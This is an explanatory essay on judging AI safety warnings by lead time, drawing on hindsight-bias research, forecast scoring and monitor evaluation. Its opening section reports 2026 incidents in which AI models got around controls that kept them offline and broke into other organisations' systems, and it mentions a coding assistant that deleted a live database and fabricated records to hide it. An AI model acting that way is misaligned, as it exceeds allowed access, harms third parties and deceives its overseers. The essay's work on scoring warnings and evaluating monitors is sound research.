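# Scoring AI safety warnings by whether they came before the problem was evident

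## What does it mean to score a warning by when it was issued?

AI companies, the institutes and evaluators that test AI systems, and individual researchers publish warnings about what those systems might do. Some warnings come true, and the people who issued them then tend to say they saw the problem coming. Scoring a warning by when it was issued is a way to check that claim. The scorer asks whether the warning was right, whether it came before the problem was evident to any competent person who looked, and how many other warnings from the same source did not come true. Most of the methods come from medicine and intelligence analysis, where people have long had to judge predictions after the outcome is known.

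A case from the summer of 2026 illustrates what there is to check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around the controls that kept them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests that July, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). There the institute matched this incident, and others involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, to a risk framework it had released in February. It also recalled two crisis exercises on loss of control that it had run in April and June 2025.

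The institute has a fair case, up to a point. In the February report, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) listed seven behaviours that could signal an approaching loss of control, the state in which operators can no longer stop or reverse what an AI system does. One was unauthorised resource acquisition, which includes gaining elevated permissions, and the July intrusion fits that description. But they gave no probability or date for any of the seven, and they declined to say how high the risk was at the time. They also described a 2025 case in which a coding assistant deleted a live database and made up records to hide it. Their scale of warning levels puts isolated incidents in deployed products at Level 2, where the institute also placed the incidents of summer 2026. On the February wording, then, the world had arguably reached Level 2 before the report came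 out, and it is hard to name any event by August that would have proved the framework wrong.

The day after OpenAI and Hugging Face jointly disclosed the cause, the research group Epoch AI made a narrower claim in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It wrote that earlier expert assessments and benchmarks had led it to expect that leading models with their safeguards off could carry out such an attack, though the details would have been hard to predict. This claim is easier to check because the benchmarks have dates and scores, but it doesn't predict that the models would actually carry out an attack. Both pieces appeared after the news, when hindsight bias (the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known) can make an old text look more prescient than it was.

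### Warnings, dates and lead time

A *warning* is a dated statement that a named harm or failure may occur, made so that someone can act on it. *Onset* is the moment a problem begins, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The *evident date* is the first date on which a competent observer with the stated access could see the problem without the warning. *Lead time* is the time from the warning to the evident date. If a problem became evident on 1 June, a warning issued on 1 March had a lead time of 92 days, and one issued on 1 July had a lead time of minus 30 days.

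A warning issued after a problem has begun can still be useful if the problem is not yet evident, so warnings should be scored against the evident date rather than the date of onset. The incidents of 2026 show the difference. Anthropic found three cases in which its model Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the earliest dated from April. The Institute also reports OpenAI's later disclosure that the company's agents were planning the Hugging Face intrusion in early May. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July. Someone outside these companies who warned of such a break-in on 1 June would have been late by the date of onset, but six weeks ahead of what any outsider could see. An engineer with access to OpenAI's logs might have seen the problem in May, so the definition has to state what the observer had access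 to. People often disagree about when a problem became evident, so scoring also needs rules for settling that date.

Other fields time warnings differently. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI models watch video and have to warn of an accident before it happens. It measures lead time from the warning to the accident, and counts a first warning as valid only if the danger is already visible. Earlier warnings are labelled "too early". Among valid first warnings, the median lead time was 1.7 seconds, and 35.1% came less than a second before the accident, which leaves a human operator almost no time to react. Models that warned more readily mostly turned misses into premature warnings rather than valid ones. Scorers of safety bodies, by contrast, give credit for warnings that came before others could see the problem. The benchmark's rule does prevent a groundless alarm from earning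 credit just because it came first. Scorers of safety bodies need another way to prevent that, and the obvious one is to count false alarms.

A warning differs from a forecast and from an incident report. A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, which may be harmless and may call for no action. A warning can also include a probability, in which case a scorer can treat it as both. An incident report describes something that has already happened, so it has no lead time for that event, although it may warn of the next one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a similar distinction from military intelligence, between an "indicator", which is a behaviour to watch for, and an "indication", which is evidence that the behaviour is occurring.

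Some warnings are general worries that name no specific harm or set no time period, so no outcome can count against them. Much published safety planning is still close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' safety policies, found that only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and that no developer published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Such policies may be sensible as management documents, but nobody can score them as forecasts.

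### The possible results

Suppose a body keeps a list of 100 possible problems, and 10 of them occur over the stated period. The body warns of 20 problems in time, and 6 of these occur. It warns of 2 more only once they are evident, and it says nothing about the other 2 that occur. Every problem on the list falls into one of five groups.

| Result | Did the body warn? | Did the problem occur in the stated period? | Number |
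|---|---|---|---|
| Timely hit | Yes, before the evident date | Yes | 6 |
| Late warning | Yes, on or after the evident date | Yes | 2 |
| Miss | No | Yes | 2 |
| False alarm | Yes | No | 14 |
| Correct silence | No | No | 76 |

*Sensitivity*, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of real problems that the body caught. Here it is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Counting late warnings as catches would raise it to 80%, so a body could gain 20 points by leaving dates out of its record, without having been any more useful. *Precision* is the share of warnings that came true, which here is 6 of the 20 timely ones, or 30%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) notes in its definitions that high precision does not mean a predictor found most of the risks. For example, a body that only ever issued one warning, and was right, would have a precision of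 100% however many problems it missed.

Whether 30% is good depends on the *base rate*, the share of listed problems that occur, which is 10% here. Choosing 20 problems at random would yield 2 hits on average, so the body did three times as well as chance. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a random choice would yield six or more hits only about once in 250 tries. The percentage of correct calls would not show this. The body was right in time on 82 problems (6 timely hits and 76 correct silences), while a body that never warned would have been right on 90.

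The closest thing to such a table from real AI incidents comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares 1,901 incidents, defined as events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, with the risk sections of filings that listed companies make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand in 852 cases, only afterwards in 99, and not at all in 950. Treated as warnings, the filings would have a sensitivity of 45%, or 50% if late disclosures are counted.

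These disclosures are not quite warnings, since companies write them for investors and to limit their own liability. The study also starts from incidents, so it has no count of disclosed risks that never materialised, which is needed to calculate precision. A company that listed every risk type would score 100%. The matching was also loose, with almost half of the valid matches resting on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Allmendinger and colleagues found no matching disclosure for 50% of incidents when they sorted risks into 24 types, 42% when they used seven broad domains, and 26% when they counted any mention of AI harm. The disclosures were the same each time, so a scorer who accepts vague statements will credit companies with more foresight.

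### Scoring probabilities

A body that attaches probabilities to its warnings gives the scorer more information. Suppose the body in the example had put 30% on each of the 20 problems it warned of in time and 5% on each of the other 80, while a rival had put 10% on all 100.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match the frequencies that follow. The first body is perfectly calibrated, because 6 of the 20 problems it put at 30% occurred, as did 4 of the 80 it put at 5%. The rival is also perfectly calibrated, because 10 of its 100 problems occurred, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide what to guard against because they don't show which problems are more likely.

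The rival lacks *discrimination*, the ability to separate problems that occur from those that do not. The first body gave the problems that occurred an average of 20%, and those that did not an average of about 9%. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen problem that occurred ranks above a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting half. The example has 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. The first body ranks the problem that occurred higher in 456 of them and ties in 388, which gives (456 + 194) / 900, or 0.72. The rival ties every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

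The *Brier score* measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the problem occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Over all 100 problems, the first body scores 0.080 and the rival 0.090, a small gap given how much they differ in usefulness. Such small gaps are typical for rare events, because most of the problems on the list were never likely to occur. Scorers disagree about which rule suits such cases.

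None of these measures accounts for when a probability was given, so the scorer has to fix the probabilities at a date before the problem became evident and ignore later revisions. Otherwise, an organization could improve its score by raising its estimate to 99% on the morning the news broke.

### Why timing matters for policy

Safeguards take time to build and laws take longer, so a correct warning can still come too late to help. To allow for this, several AI developers test for precursor capabilities, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones, and count on the gap between the two as a "safety buffer". *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways this can fail. The gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, or the dangerous ability may appear without the expected precursor, leaving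 no warning period. A careful tester who relied on precursors would then be scored as having missed the danger.

Almost everyone in the debate over AI regulation wants policy to be based on evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that two US administrations with sharply different views of regulation both told agencies to base policy on it. People disagree about what counts as evidence and how much a government should wait for. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he asked for an approach rooted in "empirical evidence and science". A group of seventeen academics argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse.

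Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote both and answer that too high a standard of evidence leads to neglect of some risks. They point out that companies disclose selectively, that some harms are hard to measure, and that a system can work well until its first disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did for nine flights. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence. They accept that thin evidence can justify delay in limiting what developers may do with their systems, but argue that it cannot justify delay in requiring developers to register models, report incidents and document risks, because those rules produce the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise treats modelling, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence alongside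 observed harm.

The sceptics' best reply is that warnings without evidence cannot be ranked. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this argument about human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. In their view, track records cannot settle which estimate to believe, because no past event is similar enough and because exaggerating very small risks barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who are identical except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence using the Brier score would take on the order of a trillion forecasts.

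That argument is sound for extinction. It has much less force against warnings like those tested in the summer of 2026, about models that escape their test environments or break into other people's systems, because such events recur and people can count them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of future skill. Here, a checked record would bear on both positions. If a body's warnings had typically come a year before the problem was evident, and three in ten had come true, a government could weigh the harm done during a year of waiting against the burden of acting on the other seven. If most of its correct warnings had come late, or it had been right no more often than chance, the record would support Newsom's side as far as that body was concerned. Neither result would automatically apply to unprecedented catastrophes, just as, in Narayanan and Kapoor's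 example, an excellent record of forecasting elections is no reason to trust a forecast about an alien landing.

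## How does knowing the outcome distort incident reviews?

People who check old warnings usually know which problems later occurred. That knowledge changes how they read the documents and how harshly they judge anyone who failed to act on them. Psychologists have measured this effect since the 1970s, and doctors and accident investigators later found it in their own reviews.

### The first experiments

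In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. The Gurkas were few but fought well in their own mountains, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with a final sentence presenting one of four endings as true. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

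| Ending | Average estimate by readers who saw no ending | Average estimate by readers who saw this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each figure in the right-hand column comes from a different group of 20 students. The figures add up to 171%, although only one of the endings can have happened. Fischhoff ran six such tests on four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who read an ending thought it had been more likely than students who read none did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The relative increase was largest for unlikely endings.

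The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. In a Hebrew-speaking group, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.78 out of 7. Those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11, and those who saw no ending rated it 4.28. Similarly, when someone searches an old risk report after an incident, a sentence that was one among many when the report was published looks more important because it matches the incident.

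Trying to ignore the ending barely helped. Fischhoff asked 80 more students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, but knowing the ending still raised the probability they gave it by an average of 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed how students at other universities had answered. Those who knew an ending put its probability 8.7 points higher than those who did not, even though they knew those other students had not seen it. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8 points. A reviewer who tries to set the outcome aside is therefore likely to overestimate both what they would have foreseen and what others should have foreseen.

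The second founding study, Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974 report, published as a journal article in 1975), used real forecasts. Students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trip to China or the Soviet Union, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and several months after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall those probabilities, and then to say which events they thought had happened.

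When students believed an event had happened, about three-quarters of them tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they really had. The share was 67% when they recalled their forecasts after two weeks, and 84% after three to six months. Fischhoff and Beyth's fitted line implies that students who had given an event a 10% chance typically remembered giving it about 58% if they thought it had occurred, though some of the points behind that line rest on five answers or fewer. Only 53% of the students who made forecasts were in class for the second round, and only some of the rest responded to a mailing.

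The effect was much weaker for events that students believed had not happened. Only 57% tended to remember lower probabilities than they had given, which is not reliably different from half. If the same holds for people who issue warnings, they will remember their record as better than it was mainly because they remember their correct warnings as more confident than they were. They will be less prone to remember their false alarms as less confident, though people can forget false alarms in other ways.

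### How large and how reliable is the effect?

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.39, about 65% of people who know the outcome would rate it as more likely than the average person who does not, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

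Both teams found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories. An incident review resembles a case history, so the average effect may overstate how much knowing the outcome distorts a review.

Recent attempts to repeat the experiment in which students tried to ignore the ending have given conflicting results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues' preregistered *Hindsight Bias* (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. FORRT also lists a failure from 2024, but its summary is worded so similarly that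 it may describe the same project. Many other studies have found the bias, so its existence is not in much doubt. But its size varies, so nobody can correct a review by subtracting ten points from every judgment.

### Three ways to inflate a warning

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three levels. The first is distorted memory ("I said it would happen"), the second is a sense of inevitability ("it had to happen"), and the third is a sense of foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"). They add that the evidence for separating the levels is still sparse and that the higher levels can influence the lower ones. The division is still useful because each level affects a claimed warning differently.

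Suppose an evaluator writes in March that AI coding agents may misuse the passwords they are given, and puts the chance of a serious case that year at 30%. One happens in September, and the evaluator may then misremember the forecast as 50%. Scoring the remembered number would improve the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.25, though the actual forecast was no better. Fischhoff and Beyth use the same two numbers to point out that the forecaster also learns the wrong lesson. A forecaster who remembers 50% will resolve to be ready for the next event that looks 50% likely, and will be surprised again when an event that looked 30% likely happens.

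Believing the incident was inevitable affects how people read the warning. Once they have an explanation of the September incident, "misuse" in the March text seems to refer to exactly what the agent did, although in March it could have meant many things. Roese and Vohs report that the bias grows with the quality of the story, and a good incident report is a story in which each step leads to the next. The same belief can also work against the person who gave the warning. A scorer who thinks the danger was obvious all along may set the evident date in February and count the evaluator's timely warning as late.

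Foreseeability concerns the forecaster's opinion of their own skill. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Bradfield and Wells in which people watched a video about a couple, learned that one partner had had an affair, and guessed which. Those told they had guessed correctly said they had paid closer attention and found the judgment easier. They also rated themselves as better at understanding people in general. An evaluator with one confirmed warning may likewise treat that single result as evidence of general skill.

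Whether people claim foresight also seems to depend on their role. Some studies find less hindsight bias after bad outcomes and others find more. One explanation that Roese and Vohs discuss is that people who were in charge tend to say nobody could have seen the problem coming, which protects them from blame, while bystanders tend to say they knew. After an AI incident, the developer would be the one in charge and outside critics would be bystanders, as were the groups that commented on the break-ins of summer 2026. Either side may be right, but a scorer should expect both claims whether or not they are true.

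### Judging the decision by its result

Hindsight bias affects judgments of how likely an event seemed, while *outcome bias* affects judgments of whether a decision was good and can occur even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose a developer is warned of a 2% chance of some harm, decides that the precaution would cost too much, and releases its model. The harm then occurs. A reviewer with hindsight bias will say that the chance must have been well above 2%, while one with outcome bias may accept the 2% and still call the release a bad decision because it ended badly.

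Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told participants the odds in order to isolate the outcome's effect on how they judged a decision. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. Twenty American students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9%.

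Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they had remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably shrank the gap. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one ending. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said outcomes should not count when judging a decision showed the effect (0.64, with a wide margin of error), so agreeing with the principle is not enough to make someone follow it.

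Outcome bias also distorts how people judge warnings that did not come true. If a well-calibrated organization issues ten warnings, each giving a 30% probability of harm, about seven will not come true. Each of those seven may have been worth issuing, given the harm at stake and what people knew at the time, but individually they look like mistakes. A careless warning that happens to come true, meanwhile, looks wise. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the work behind a warning.

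### Reviews of real accidents

Students judging short stories might not behave like professionals judging their own field. An American project that began in 1985 studied closed malpractice claims against anaesthetists and relied on independent reviewers to judge whether the care had been adequate. The investigators therefore examined whether the review process itself introduced bias, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's report *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

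*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) tested whether the severity of an injury changes how doctors judge the care that led to it. The researchers took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. Severity had a significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs.

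These are large effects for experienced reviewers working on familiar material. The full effect of knowing the outcome may be larger, because every reviewer knew that something had gone wrong and only the severity differed. Hugh and Dekker, in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence* (2009), add that the reviewers in this study were also more willing to pass judgment at all when the injury was severe. If AI incidents work the same way, reviewers will be more confident about who ignored which warning after a dramatic incident than after a minor one, even when the evidence is no better.

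Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, describes three ways the distortion gets into a written report, mostly with examples from aviation. In one, investigators collect scattered pieces of evidence and arrange them around a theme that only the outcome suggests. For example, after an airliner hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the official investigators attributed the crew's errors partly to haste. They cited the captain's request to keep the speed up during the descent and, ten minutes later, a four-second exchange in which the pilots accepted a different runway. Dekker objects that the investigators supplied the theme of haste themselves, by connecting actions that were spread over more than half an hour of flying and that each had their own reasons at the time.

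Anyone with a large archive can build a claim of early warning in the same way. An organization that has published 200 pages on AI risk can take a sentence from one report, a scenario from another and a remark from a workshop, and present them as a single prediction of what happened. Every quotation may be accurate, but nobody made the combined prediction before the event.

Dekker's second mechanism is listing what people could have done to avoid the accident. He accepts that this can help in designing safeguards, but it does not explain why they acted as they did. It also makes a confusing series of events look like a set of simple choices, each of which they seem to have got wrong. A claim that begins "If the company had heeded our report" has this form. It may be true without showing that the company had any reason to single out that report from the others it received.

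The third distortion is judging people against information that was available but that they did not notice. After the Cali crash, the aircraft's manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew that they were turning left. Dekker distinguishes data that were physically present from data that a busy person, with other tasks and expectations, could have been expected to observe. A warning on page 140 of a report that lists 60 risks was available to every developer who downloaded it, but a reasonable reader might not have noticed it. Knowing the outcome makes it hard to judge fairly whether they would have. Dekker argues from chosen examples, so his paper is better evidence of how these distortions happen than of how often they do.

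### What helps?

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers about hindsight bias, but this does not seem to work. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field he started, concludes that warning people has no discernible effect. That fits the early experiments, in which students tried to disregard the outcome and could not. A paragraph about hindsight at the front of an incident report is harmless, but it is no reason to trust the rest of the report more.

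Asking reviewers to argue for other outcomes has better support. Roese and Vohs call this the "consider-the-opposite" strategy and describe it as consistently effective. In one study they cite, physicians learned the correct diagnosis of a case and then estimated how likely each candidate diagnosis had been. Physicians who first had to give a reason each diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias, but they still showed some. Other studies found similar benefits in accounting, law and political analysis.

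Across a wider set of studies, however, Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in those that tried to reduce it. Their result combines good methods with useless ones and compares different studies, so it does not refute the experiments on this strategy. It does suggest that the gain is modest or easy to lose.

Roese and Vohs advise asking people for no more than two or three alternative outcomes, because people who struggle to think of ten conclude that the real outcome was the only plausible one. The alternatives should also be outcomes that could have followed from the same situation. A thought such as "if she had trained harder, she would have won" can increase hindsight bias, because it supplies a neat cause for her loss. After an AI incident, reviewers could usefully explain how the same system might have run for another year without trouble, or failed in a very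 different way.

A more ambitious remedy is to give a separate panel only the documents that existed before the event. The panel would estimate the chances of several possible problems, including some that never occurred, and the organizers would compare its estimates with those of reviewers who know the outcome. If the panel gives the actual incident a 10% chance and the informed reviewers say the risk was 40% at the time, the gap roughly measures the reviewers' hindsight bias.

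The case for using reviewers who do not know the outcome is strong in principle, since they cannot be swayed by it. Fischhoff measured hindsight bias by comparing people who knew an outcome with people who did not. The method's value in real reviews is less certain, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* says only that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives might help. Someone has to choose the documents, and if that person knows the outcome, the selection can give it away. Giving reviewers everything published before a cut-off date would avoid this but require a great deal of reading. For a famous incident, it may also be hard to find experts who have not heard of it.

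Hiding the outcome from ordinary reviewers is also difficult. Hugh and Dekker consider the known remedies relatively ineffective in negligence cases, partly because it is hard to keep the outcome from expert witnesses. Partial concealment is more practical. The anaesthetists' ratings changed by about 30 points when only the severity of the harm differed, so withholding the severity until reviewers had rated the decisions would remove a known source of distortion, even if everyone could guess that something had gone wrong. An organization can also copy Caplan and colleagues' design and send some of its reviewers a file with a different outcome. This measures how much the outcome affects its reviewers' ratings, though it does not remove the bias.

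A dated copy of the original forecast guards against distorted memory, but only if the forecaster looks at it. In the Nixon study, students who had written down their predictions reconstructed them about as badly as students who had made none. The copy doesn't guard against the other two levels, because a reader who knows the outcome can still read too much into an accurate text.

### When hindsight is just learning

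Some of what looks like bias may be good reasoning. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Four draws, with each ball put back, have produced two of each colour, so the best estimate for the next draw is 50% blue. The fifth ball is blue. This is evidence of a higher share of blue balls, so the estimate should rise (to about 57% if every mix was equally likely at the start). Similarly, a serious AI incident is evidence that such incidents are more likely than people thought, and a reviewer would be wrong to ignore it.

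Some evidence suggests that hindsight bias and learning go together. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which people judged the values of objects and then learned the true values of some of them. They later misremembered their judgments as closer to the truth, but they also made better estimates for new objects. Dekker and Hugh note that Dekker later described hindsight bias as a useful adaptation that helps people prepare for future failures.

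This reply justifies a higher estimate for the next incident, but not a higher estimate of what someone said or could have known before the last one. Roese and Vohs likewise say that knowledge gained from an outcome is useful for current and future decisions but leads to error when people use it to judge those who did not have it. In the urn example, 57% is the right estimate for the sixth draw, but the forecaster still did not say 57% before the fifth.

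Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is fair evidence against a decision when the reviewer cannot see what the decision-maker knew, especially when the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. This exception matters for AI companies, which know much more about their systems than outsiders do. If a model causes harm and its developer will not release the test results, outsiders can reasonably suspect that the results contained a warning. But the outcome is a weak substitute for the documents, and it loses its value as evidence once reviewers can read what the developer knew at the time.

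## How can one tell when a problem became evident?

A warning's lead time is the time between the warning and the date the problem became evident. A dated copy shows when the warning was made, but a scorer has to choose the evident date, often years later. A study of a hospital alarm shows how much can depend on that choice.

### One alarm with three cut-off times

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. The company Epic Systems sells a model meant to flag high-risk patients before they develop it. The model uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a new risk score, from 0 to 100, every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed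 sepsis in 3,766 of those stays, or 4.9%.

For each hospital stay, the researchers took the model's highest score before each of three cut-offs. The first was discharge, which included every score. The second was when the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The third and strictest was either when the patient met those criteria or the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, whichever came first, because such an order suggests that a clinician already suspects sepsis.

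| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians began tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model appeared to give good warnings when every score was counted, but it ranked patients slightly worse than chance when only the scores from before clinicians acted were counted. Its precision at that stage was 5%, about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so an alert was no more informative than picking a patient at random.

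Researchers typically use the middle cut-off, which includes only scores from before the patient meets the definition of sepsis. But in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The formal criteria were therefore met too late to mark when the problem became evident, and using them gave the model credit for predicting sepsis that clinicians already suspected.

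### Label leakage

*Label leakage* is a predictor's use of information that exists only because someone already suspected the outcome. For example, a doctor orders a blood culture because they suspect an infection. A model that raises its score when the order appears will often be right, but its warning comes after the doctor's suspicion. The Epic model used antibiotics as an input. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* that they suspect some of the data encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

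*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes label leakage from the more familiar mistake of feeding a model information from the future, such as a discharge code written after the event. Checking timestamps catches that mistake but not label leakage, because the doctor's order was already in the record when the model used it.

The Epic model's performance may also have fallen because an earlier cut-off leaves it with less data. The median sepsis patient had 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the sepsis criteria, but only 22 when clinicians first acted. To test this explanation, Kamran and colleagues divided patients into five groups by the number of orders available. The model did worse with the earlier cut-off in all five, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose. They also built a simple model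 that used no clinicians' orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first test or treatment, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

Kamran and colleagues conclude that both explanations probably apply. The simple model lost 0.09 and the Epic model lost 0.15, which suggests that about three-fifths of the Epic model's drop came from having earlier and thinner data, and the rest from its reliance on what clinicians did. This split is only a rough estimate, because the two models differ in other ways and nursing scores may themselves reflect a nurse's worry.

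The result also depends on which order counts as the sign of suspicion. The AUROC was 0.61 before the first order for fluids and 0.53 before the first blood culture. None of these orders shows exactly when a clinician became suspicious. A doctor may worry for hours before writing anything down, and some hospitals order lactate tests routinely. The study also covers only one medical centre, and the large drop it found is not inevitable. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison at four health systems and found that a newer version of the model lost only about 0.01 to 0.03 in AUROC.

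### Detection and early warning in AI monitors

Tests of AI monitors can have the same flaw. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which a language model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They tested probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations and score each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes. A probe is most useful if it gives a warning before the repetition starts, but the usual measures only show whether it can tell a failed response from a healthy one.

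The evaluation method, PREWARN, first marks the onset of each failure, which here is the first token of the first loop. It then limits false alarms. In the main results, the researchers used a separate set of data to set a threshold at which at most 5% of healthy responses triggered the alarm, and they kept that threshold for the real test. Finally, PREWARN compares each monitor's timing with that of random alarms held to the same limit.

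On the model Apertus, a probe's AUROC stayed above 0.96 whichever layer it read. Yet the probe flagged a share of the 256 tokens before the onset that was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. In an extreme case, a rule that flagged responses only when they hit the length limit had an AUROC of 0.999 but never gave an early warning.

One rule, which measured how much of the recent text repeated earlier text, did little better than random alarms at giving early warning. Its first alarm came before the onset in 27% of the Apertus loops it flagged, compared with 25% for random alarms and 66% for a standard probe. On another model, Mistral, the equivalent probe caught 99% of loops but seldom gave early warning, and its typical first alarm came 108 tokens after the onset.

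These results depend on where the onset is placed. De Negri and colleagues put it at the start of the first loop, before a reader can see any repetition, and they note that a later onset would make every alarm look earlier. Their own labels, which an AI judge marked and human reviewers then checked, show this effect. For ten of the 139 confirmed Apertus failures, the judge had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens later than the reviewers did. With the reviewers' labels, the measured share of the warning window that monitors flagged fell by up to 5 percentage points on the main test and up to 12 on prompts from new sources.

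A scorer who is unsure when a problem became evident should know which way an error in the date would shift the result. When the annotators of *PaSBench-Video* could not tell when a danger became visible, they chose the later moment. A later date favors an organization that claims to have seen an AI problem coming, because it lengthens the lead time of every warning, so a cautious scorer would choose the earlier date.

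### Four dates for the same problem

Someone might say an AI problem became evident at any of at least four points. Before anyone has seen the problem, researchers may argue that it will arise. They may then produce it in a laboratory, often under conditions designed to bring it out. A company may see it in its own logs, and the public may hear of it only when the company discloses it. The order varies, since a company can run into a problem that no researcher had thought of.

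An argument alone should not usually set the evident date, because it gives people a reason to look for a problem that may not be visible yet. If arguments counted, a well-argued warning would make the problem evident on the day it came out, and its lead time would be zero. The definition avoids this by counting only what an observer could see without the warning. Similarly, Yang and colleagues require that a hospital model under test play no part in deciding when a patient's decline became recognizable.

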